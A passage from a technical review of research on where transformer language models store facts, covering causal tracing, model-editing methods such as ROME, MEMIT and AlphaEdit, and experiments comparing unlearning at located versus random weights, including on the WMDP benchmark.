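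The group's block swap replaces the entire feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about books and their authors. In the 2025 version, the transformer gave the new facts with more than 99% accuracy, and its loss on other tokens rose by about 3%. The near-perfect score for swapping in the 2026 paper combined how often the edited facts changed, how often other facts stayed the same, and how often edits carried over to rephrased questions. AlphaEdit, the best existing method tested, scored 0.550 on layers trained by gradient descent with 10% of the facts edited. On layers built by formula, swapping stayed above 0.98 and the best alternative scored 0.847, so how well ordinary editing works depends partly on how the layer came to store its facts.

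Swapping works so well because the researchers have the full list of facts and can build a new layer from it. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model. The researchers also had to make several changes to the transformer before it would use the inserted layer. They removed the residual connections to force information through the feed-forward layer, and fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to pass vectors on unchanged. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that this prevented the attention weights from becoming "an alternative fact store". The block swap therefore shows that a transformer can keep its facts in a feed-forward layer when the design leaves few other places to store them.

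### Can attention store facts too?

In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025) prove that a transformer can memorize associations without feed-forward layers. Their model has one attention layer and must learn an arbitrary next token for each text in a set. With H heads of size h and vectors of d numbers, it can memorize at least H·h + d of these associations, however long the texts are. In the proof, the attention patterns turn the texts into sufficiently different vectors, and the output matrix is then found by solving a system of linear equations with one condition per text.

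Trained networks did better than this guarantee. On all 2,500 two-token texts from a 50-token vocabulary, the number memorized grew linearly with H, as in the proof, but quadratically with h. The attention-only network also outperformed one with a feed-forward layer at equal parameter counts. Dana and colleagues attribute this to feed-forward layers being harder to optimize. They still think these layers have greater capacity and expect that to matter more in large language models.

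Frozen-MLP's results also suggest that attention can store facts. Frozen-MLP recalled 19% of its table, while a random transformer from Zhong and Andreas recalled 4.5% of the same kind of table. Judging by Frozen-MLP's parameter counts, the two models had the same width and depth, and the main difference was that Frozen-MLP's attention weights were trained. The designs differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the gain is about 2.6 bits per attention weight by the simpler count, not far below the standard model's average.

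It is well established that feed-forward layers can store facts, and in most of these experiments transformers memorized much less when those layers weren't trainable. The evidence that ordinary training puts facts there rather than in attention is weaker. The most direct test, the hybrid, used a one-layer network and random bits, and in the freezing experiments the feed-forward layers had more weights than attention. It is reasonable to conclude that facts are stored mostly in the feed-forward layers, with attention contributing, but not that they are stored only in the feed-forward layers.

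These experiments also don't tie a fact to particular neurons, and Dong and colleagues explicitly don't claim that they do. In an associative memory, it may not be useful to ask which weights hold a fact, because each product v·kᵀ is spread over the whole matrix and every weight contains a little of many facts. Adding another product, (v_new − v_old)·kᵀ, can still change a single fact, and rank-one editing methods build on this idea. But the change also affects every query that overlaps with k. In the simple four-country memory, an edit that made French the language of Portugal would give French a score of 0.5 for a query about Spain.

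## Editing facts in trained models: does location predict success?

Model editing offers a practical test of whether the layer where an ordinary language model stores a fact is also the best place to change it. The dominant family of editing methods, known as locate-then-edit, started from the assumption that it is.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal states that matter when a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

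1. **Clean run:** the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. **Corrupted run:** they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually stops answering "Seattle".
3. **Restored run:** they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The recovery in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that vector matters. In one example from Hase and colleagues, the probability was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. A vector that brought it back to 0.47 would have recovered about half the loss.

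Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, regained 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs regained up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

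Meng and colleagues also restored vectors in low layers while holding the feed-forward outputs at that token in their corrupted state. This removed most of the restored vectors' effect, but holding the attention outputs instead did not. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network look up the subject's properties, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

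### Rewriting one fact with ROME

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats W, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, as an associative memory that links keys to values. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. **Find the key k\*.** Run the name through the model after 50 short random texts and average the layer's inner activations at the name's last token.
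2. **Find the value v\*.** Use gradient descent to find an output vector for the layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were. No weights change yet.
3. **Change the matrix:**

W_new = W + (v\* − W·k\*)·(C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹·k\*)ᵀ·k\*)

Here C is the sum of k·kᵀ over the keys already stored, and Meng and colleagues estimate this sum from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*.

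The matrix C limits interference with other facts. Suppose keys have two entries and k\* is (1, 1). Suppose also that existing keys mostly use the first entry, so C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Then C⁻¹·k\* is (0.01, 1), and a query with the key (1, 0) receives only 1% of the change. If the formula used k\* in place of C⁻¹·k\*, that query would receive 50%.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited prompts but reduced the score for similar subjects to 40.4%.

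Averaged over many facts, edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly the location found by tracing. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores facts there. But they also conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well, which would make the exact layer unimportant.

### What MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

ROME was meant for single edits, and its results on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, began to deteriorate at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and divides the change among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In each layer it adds

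Δ = R·K₁ᵀ·(C₀ + K₁·K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

to W. The columns of K₁ are the new keys, R contains the output changes wanted from that layer, and C₀ is a scaled version of C. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, but ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly while MEMIT minimizes squared error. With the same C in the two-entry example, MEMIT would make only half the wanted change to the output for k\*, in return for disturbing the key (1, 0) half as much. After 10,000 simultaneous edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% for reworded prompts.

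*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) goes further in protecting old facts. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions those keys hardly use, called the null space, and restricts every change to these directions. If existing keys in the two-entry example never used the second entry, an edit confined to that entry would not affect them. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to earlier edits.

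The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits, made in consecutive batches of 100. All figures are percentages. The last column uses zsRE, a set of factual questions.

| Method | New answer preferred | Same, reworded prompts | Similar subjects still right | zsRE answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
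| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

AlphaEdit has a proof that it leaves preserved knowledge unchanged, yet the score for similar subjects fell by more than 21 points. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and in practice Fang and colleagues also treat directions that are used slightly as free to edit.

### Tracing does not predict where edits work

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had used averages over many facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, traced each one, and then used ROME to edit it at each of nine layers separately. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the usual editing range of layers 4 to 9, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

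They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the maximum possible rise. If location predicted success, edits should score higher at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variation in edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%.

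The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, which left little for tracing to predict. Most of that variation probably came from failures at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Results for reworded prompts are more informative because the layer explained only 27.9% of their variation, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

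Hase and colleagues then looked for a version of the task in which tracing would help:

- **Tracing reversal** makes the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact amplification** raises it.
- **Fact forcing** makes the model give the true answer even when the subject is noisy, which closely matches the set-up of causal tracing.

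They repeated each task with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows the percentage of variation in edit success that is explained without and with the tracing effect.

| Task | ROME, layer only | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer only | Same, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
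| Fact erasure | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

Tracing added at most 3.2 points in any combination, and that was for fact forcing, a task with little practical use. For erasure, where knowing the location seems most valuable, it never added more than 0.3 points. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, the zsRE dataset, and a different localization method that sets internal vectors to zero.

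Tracing was still useful for directing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. The evidence therefore supports using tracing to learn how these models usually process facts, but not to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact. The best layer also depends on the goal. Hase and colleagues found that later layers were generally better for preserving the subject's other properties, while earlier layers tended to do better on the other measures.

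### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

One explanation is that the edit overrides the stored fact without changing it. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If other layers together add 5 to the score for "Seattle", an edited layer that adds 8 to the score for "Paris" will make the model answer "Paris", whether it comes before or after them. ROME is well suited to this because it finds v\* with the rest of the model running, and so accounts for what the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues favor this explanation, writing that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that freely rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

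Another explanation is that tracing follows a signal rather than locating where the fact is stored. A restored vector contains everything earlier layers have added, including the subject's identity, and later layers may be the ones that look up the fact. For example, a frozen random feed-forward layer that receives "Space Needle" produces an output specific to that name, so restoring the output could help later layers recover the answer even though the random layer had learned nothing. Meng and colleagues held feed-forward outputs in their corrupted state, which shows that the signal depends on those layers but not that their weights contain the fact.

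The third possibility is redundancy. If a model keeps several copies of a fact, or spreads it over many layers, almost any edit will reach part of it. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes earlier work that found separate groups of neurons that could each express the same fact alone. Hase and colleagues tested a version of this idea on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing should have predicted success better for these facts, but it raised the explained variation only from 92.7% to 92.9%. Redundancy can't easily explain the whole result, unless tracing also missed some of the copies.

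Experiments with frozen components make it more plausible that edits override stored facts. Networks can learn a task by training only their biases, and attention can memorize associations without any feed-forward layers, so more than one layer of a trained model could probably take a new fact. ROME and MEMIT also resemble training a readout. They freeze the rest of the network, use a layer's inner activations as fixed features, and calculate the output weights with a formula much like ridge regression. A readout with enough features can fit any outputs, so fitting the new fact is weak evidence about where the old one was. The edit's success on reworded prompts, with limited damage elsewhere, is more telling.

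### Do facts have fixed neurons?

Some researchers look for facts in individual units of the feed-forward layers. In 2022, Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for units that an attribution method identifies as important for a fact. The method estimates how much each unit contributes to the answer. If a fact has its own neurons, the method should identify the same ones for different wordings of the same question.

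Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found that different wordings of the same fact usually don't lead to the same neurons. They located the neurons for several wordings of each fact, then divided the number found for more than one wording by the total number found. If three wordings gave neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}, the score would be 1/7, or 0.14. In LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters, three localization methods all classed 77% of facts as inconsistent, meaning their scores fell below a chosen threshold. These facts averaged about 0.03. The 77% depends on the threshold, but even facts above it averaged less than 0.2.

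They then tried to erase facts by setting the relevant weights to zero. When they used the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording and 0.04 on others. Using the neurons for all wordings raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but reduced the score for leaving unrelated answers alone from 0.90 to 0.50. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 105%. A compromise that favored neurons active across wordings scored 0.30 on other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9%.

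Chen and colleagues instead propose "query localization", in which neurons are tied to a question and attention selects among them. Their evidence is that weakening the strongest attention signals reduced the activity of the neurons for the question being asked but had little effect on other neurons.

The finding is stronger evidence against storage in fixed neurons than against storage in feed-forward layers. In an associative memory, each fact is spread over the whole matrix, so the most active units could vary even if the matrix stored the fact only once. ROME's edits hold up much better when prompts are reworded, partly because ROME takes its key from the subject's last token. In these models, a token's representation depends only on the text up to that token, so changing the words after "Space Needle" can't change the key. The reworded prompts in CounterFact also keep the subject's name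 unchanged, which makes them an easy test for ROME.

### Implied facts

An edit should also change whatever follows from it. If the Space Needle is in Paris, people near it probably speak French. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues built a test for them, and Zhong and colleagues released MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining an edited fact with others. Both groups found that models often recall an edited fact correctly but get its consequences wrong.

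This may be because ROME's edited layer outputs the new value when it receives a key close to k\*, which the model computes from the subject's name. A question about "the tower built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair" may not produce a close enough key. Reversing a sentence can also defeat an edit. According to the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, GPT stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. MEMIT has the same limitation.

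Editing one fact sometimes leads a model to produce fabricated claims that fit the new fact. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine.

### Damage from many edits

Damage from repeated edits can accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J repeatedly and found that MEMIT damaged the model more gradually than ROME and was less prone to a single edit that disabled it. The paper conjectures that changing only one layer is more destabilizing because models store each fact across several. Fang and colleagues report that with older methods, LLaMA3's scores on six general language tasks approached zero after 2,000 edits, while AlphaEdit preserved them through 3,000.

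*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of AlphaEdit's scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, 8 billion parameters | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA3.2, 3 billion | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
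| GPT-J, 6 billion | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |

This score compares only two answers, so choosing between them at random would give 50%. All four models scored close to that after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the null space, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's return to 98%. They leave open whether GPT-J really recovered or the evaluation was faulty.

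The edits also hurt performance on other tests. By 10,000 edits, the larger LLaMA3 model's score had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU exam questions and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. After about 5,000 edits, it also became worse at judging which requests to refuse.

High editing scores can hide such damage, because a model can prefer the right answer without being able to write a sensible sentence. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 facts. The tuned model preferred the new answer 99.4% of the time but could no longer produce usable text. Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent text from models edited with AlphaEdit, even at 2,000 edits. Part of the cause was probably a fault in the text-generation code, which also affected unedited models. Replacing that code appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited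 ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing itself caused the remaining problem.

AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 preferred the new answer 99.8% of the time, and its score for similar subjects fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. Gemma 2 preferred the new answer only 45% of the time. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is an extra normalization step after Gemma's feed-forward layers, which rescales the edited output before it joins the residual stream. The method also failed on Phi-3, but this is weak evidence against it because the unedited model's choices between true and false answers were already close to random.

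### Editing without a theory of storage

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this. Someone who wants to correct an outdated fact needs the model to give the new answer and keep its other abilities. They can test both without knowing where the old fact was, and can find a good layer by trial. Hase and colleagues themselves note that ROME and MEMIT work well, and that always choosing an early-to-middle layer works better than choosing a layer by tracing each fact.

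The progress from MEMIT to AlphaEdit supports this view. AlphaEdit kept MEMIT's general approach but used a projection to change the directions in which the weights could move. Accuracy on zsRE after 2,000 edits rose from 35% to 94%, without a better account of where facts are stored. Adding the same projection to three older methods improved their editing scores by an average of 28%. Block swapping did even better than AlphaEdit, but it needs a full list of the layer's facts.

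The failure on Gemma suggests that someone editing a model still has to know which token produces the key and how a layer's output reaches the answer. Meng and colleagues hope that understanding these computations better will make editing more transparent than fine-tuning.

The defense works when an edit only needs to change the model's answer. An edit that makes "Paris" outweigh "Seattle" as a tower's location may leave the original association in the weights, which does little harm here. That association would matter far more if the edit were meant to make the original information unrecoverable.

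## Unlearning at located weights compared with random weights

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) define full unlearning as leaving no information about the unlearned facts in the weights. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and a model had learned that date instead, full unlearning would produce the same final weights, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, Y is the true answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

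Many unlearning methods locate the weights that seem to store the knowledge, then change only those. As with fine-tuning a chosen subset, changing an equal number of random weights in the same way tests whether the choice matters.

### RMU and the WMDP benchmark

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. A model without this knowledge should score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, but still do well on ordinary exams such as MMLU.

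The same group introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). On hazardous text, training pushes the model's internal vectors at a chosen depth toward a fixed random direction. On ordinary text, a second loss term penalizes any departure from the original vectors. The random direction contains no information about the hazardous subject, so later layers receive a signal they can't use. But training can reduce this loss without changing the weights that store the facts, since a few weights that detect the subject and redirect the signal would be enough.

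### What relearning tests recover

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. After unlearning, they trained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that no one could infer from those. They then divided its accuracy by that of the original model after the same training.

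This ratio was at least 88% for every method on knowledge from pretraining, which included dates of historical events, exam questions and a filtered version of WMDP. These results are for unlearning that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after relearning.

The ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing earns some points. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, which still keeps most (82%) of the original's lead over guessing.

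The results were different for facts learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, and the ratio was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it was still high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, 35% is not far above guessing, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset.

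They also used frozen layers to create a model that was certain to retain facts after unlearning. They trained it on birth years with the second half of its layers frozen, then froze the first half and applied unlearning to the second. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 98% to 35%, but relearning quickly brought it back to 83%. The unlearning could not have erased the facts from the first half, because those weights were frozen while it was applied.

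A relearning test gives weaker evidence when it fails to recover the unlearned facts than when it recovers them, because a model might suppress each fact separately, in a way that relearning other facts doesn't undo. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't measure whether a broad capability is gone.

### Located weights against random weights

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, compared unlearning at located weights with unlearning at random weights in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). The models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and had to forget a tenth of them, the forget set. The weights were selected in groups called value vectors. Each inner unit of a feed-forward layer has one, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its unit's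 activity. Three localization methods ranked the vectors by their relevance to the forget set. Unlearning then updated only the top 10% of vectors or, as a control, a random 10%.

Stronger unlearning usually damages other knowledge, so comparing methods at one arbitrary point on this trade-off can be misleading. Lee and colleagues therefore used two scores. The first, the trade-off score, is based on extraction strength, the largest share of an answer that a model can complete when given the words before it. If a model needs the first 4 words of a 10-word answer to produce the other 6, the extraction strength is 0.6. Unlearning should lower extraction strength on the forget set and keep it high on the retain set. The score is the area under a curve that plots success at one against success at the other. The second score measures forgetting when the model's general usefulness has fallen to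 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both scores.

| Vectors updated | Llama 3.1, trade-off | Llama 3.1, forgetting | OLMo 2, trade-off | OLMo 2, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Located by activity | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| Located by MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| Located by WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

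The random vectors scored highest in every column, though some leads were tiny. This might only mean that the three methods identified the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones. They trained each model on the retain set with all its weights free, then froze everything except a random 10% of the value vectors and trained it on the forget set. They then tried to unlearn the forget set by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%. The table shows trade-off scores for four unlearning objectives, averaged over five runs.

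| Objective | Llama 3.1, other vectors | Llama 3.1, true location | OLMo 2, other vectors | OLMo 2, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

NPO and DPO are objectives that train the model to avoid the answers it is meant to forget. Across both scores, the true location did better in nine comparisons and the other vectors did better in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With only five runs, a small advantage could have gone undetected, but probably not a large one.

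Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct objective, training each feed-forward layer to reproduce the outputs it gave before the model learned the forget set. Updating the other vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as updating the true ones.

Unlearning, like editing, can leave a fact stored while other weights cancel its effect. If the planted weights add 5 to the score for an author's birthplace, unlearning can reduce that contribution to 0 or train other weights to add −5. In the second case, the birthplace is still in the weights, and later training that disturbs the −5 could bring it back. The scores in both tables measure the model's outputs, so they can't distinguish the two cases. They show that unlearning can suppress an answer equally well at many locations, but not that the results are equally durable.

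### The same control in image classifiers

In July 2026, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues applied a similar control to SalUn, a popular unlearning method for image classifiers, in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. SalUn selects the weights with the largest gradients on the images to be forgotten, then trains only those weights, teaching the network random wrong labels for those images. The researchers made an 18-layer ResNet forget one class at a time. They compared training the half of the weights that SalUn selected with training a random half and training all the weights, keeping everything else the same.

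In all three versions, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0%. To see what remained inside the network, the researchers averaged its final features for five images of that class, then tried to recognize other images of the class by how close their features were to this average. On CIFAR-10, this worked for 93.2% of images with SalUn's weights, 93.9% with random weights and 93.6% with all weights, compared with only 41.5% in a network retrained without the class. The choice of weights made no practical difference, and none of the three versions came close to erasing the class.

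One reason may be that SalUn's selections were hardly specific to the class. Its selections for two different classes overlapped by 40%, as did its selections for the forget set and the retain set. Two random halves of a network would overlap by one third, because they share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters.

Habbati and colleagues also found that about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set was in the later layers, so every version mostly changed the same region. They tested this explanation by freezing the last stage and the readout and training only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so training could suppress the answer without changing the last stage.

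Depth did affect what remained. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the test based on average features recognized 59% of the forgotten images after early-layer training but only 25.5% after SalUn, about the same as in a network retrained without the class. However, a linear probe could still identify the class about 92% of the time after either method, so SalUn may not have removed it. The probe also reached 87% in the retrained network, evidently because features learned from other classes are good enough to distinguish a new one. This leaves the probe little room to detect real removal.

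*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for localization. Its method adapts Maini and colleagues' search for important channels, resets the weights it selects and retrains them. On three image datasets, it outperformed SalUn and methods that update the whole network. Resetting a weight destroys whatever it held, whereas further training may only compensate for it, so choosing the right weights may matter more with this approach. But the main measures were again based on the network's outputs, so the result doesn't rule out surviving information in its features.

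### Evidence that location helps

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the usual localization methods target the wrong stage of recall. Like Meng and colleagues, they describe recall as a lookup in feed-forward layers, after which other parts of the network extract the answer. Causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues found to be a poor guide for editing, chooses parts by their effect on the output, so it tends to find the extraction stage. If that stage is disrupted, the network can still retrieve the fact by another route.

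Guo and colleagues tested this with facts about which sport an athlete plays. They trained a probe on each layer's output and took the lookup stage to be the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply. In the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, these were layers 2 to 7. They then fine-tuned only the feed-forward layers in that range. The table shows accuracy in percent after they trained the model to forget which athletes play basketball. Lower is better in the first two columns.

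| Parts updated | Original question format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Targeting the lookup layers worked best when the question format changed, and it caused the least damage to MMLU. Updating random parts caused almost no forgetting, unlike the random vectors in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The training settings may be partly responsible, because Guo and colleagues reused the causal-tracing settings for the random parts even though they found that the best learning rate depended strongly on which parts they updated.

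In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited the model to change the sports it associated with 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained it on the true sports of half of them. This recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the other half when they had edited the parts chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. The lookup layers' advantage over random parts was much less clear, and they describe the random and whole-model baselines as "competitive". When they repeated the test with facts from CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% whichever parts they had edited, so it revealed little about location.

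Probes of the internal vectors support the distinction between stages. After edits guided by causal tracing, a probe could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. Probes were least able to recover it after edits to the lookup layers. This is good evidence for intervening before a fact enters the residual stream, but it concerns whole layers and doesn't show that a fact is stored in particular weights within them.

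*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with parts of a model that hazardous and useful knowledge share. It finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set. A circuit is a collection of parts and connections that reproduces the model's behavior on that data. CLUE then expresses both circuits as logical formulas and uses a solver to decide which parts to change. Suppose either part A or part B is enough to produce a hazardous answer, while a useful task needs both B and C. Blocking the hazardous answer means disabling both A and B. CLUE would train A on the forget set alone, train B on both sets because the useful task also needs it, and leave C unchanged.

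The table shows results for the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, with a sentiment-classification task as the retain set. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Weights changed | WMDP accuracy | Sentiment accuracy | Average on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 55.5 | 72.7 | 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 100 | 32.8 | 63.2 | 35.2 |
| WAGLE | 90.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 38.4 |
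| CLUE | 58.2 | 26.7 | 91.0 | 38.8 |

CLUE did best in every column, and its WMDP accuracy was close to chance. But the average on unrelated tasks fell from 62% to 39%, so the model lost far more than its knowledge of cyberattacks. The sentiment score rose above the original because CLUE trains on that task. CLUE also changed 58% of the weights, and it was compared mainly with other localization methods and whole-model training. Updating a random 58% would be a better control, because updating fewer weights may limit the damage wherever those weights are.

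### Planting facts in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted facts in known weights, as Lee and colleagues had, but they chose individual weights and then measured how accurately unlearning methods found them. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, normalization layers and last two blocks. They masked gradients so that text about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text changed all the weights. The forget set came from three groups and the retain set from the other three, so the facts to forget and the facts to keep were in separate weights.

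Both models memorized enough email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers for the experiment. In preliminary tests, masks of whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons worked about as well as masks of scattered individual weights. So before training, it largely didn't matter which positions were chosen, and a random 5% was enough.

The number of weights mattered more. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized the facts well enough to be useful. The models probably had trouble learning the facts through so few weights. They can hardly have lacked storage space, since 1% of the smaller model is roughly 10 million weights, or nearly 2,000 for each of the about 5,400 entries in a group's profiles (200 people with up to 27 details each). Even at 5%, the models memorized less than they did when all their weights could change.

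To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored every weight by how much unlearning had changed it. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget groups' masks scored higher than a randomly chosen weight outside them. This probability is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. Suppose two weights inside the masks changed by 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The weight inside the masks changed more in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect precision gives an AUC of 1, and changing weights without regard to location gives 0.5.

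Besides a large change, they scored two other possible signs of precision: whether unlearning reversed the change made when the model learned the facts, and whether it changed a weight more than it did in a model without planted facts. They reported each method's best result across these kinds of score.

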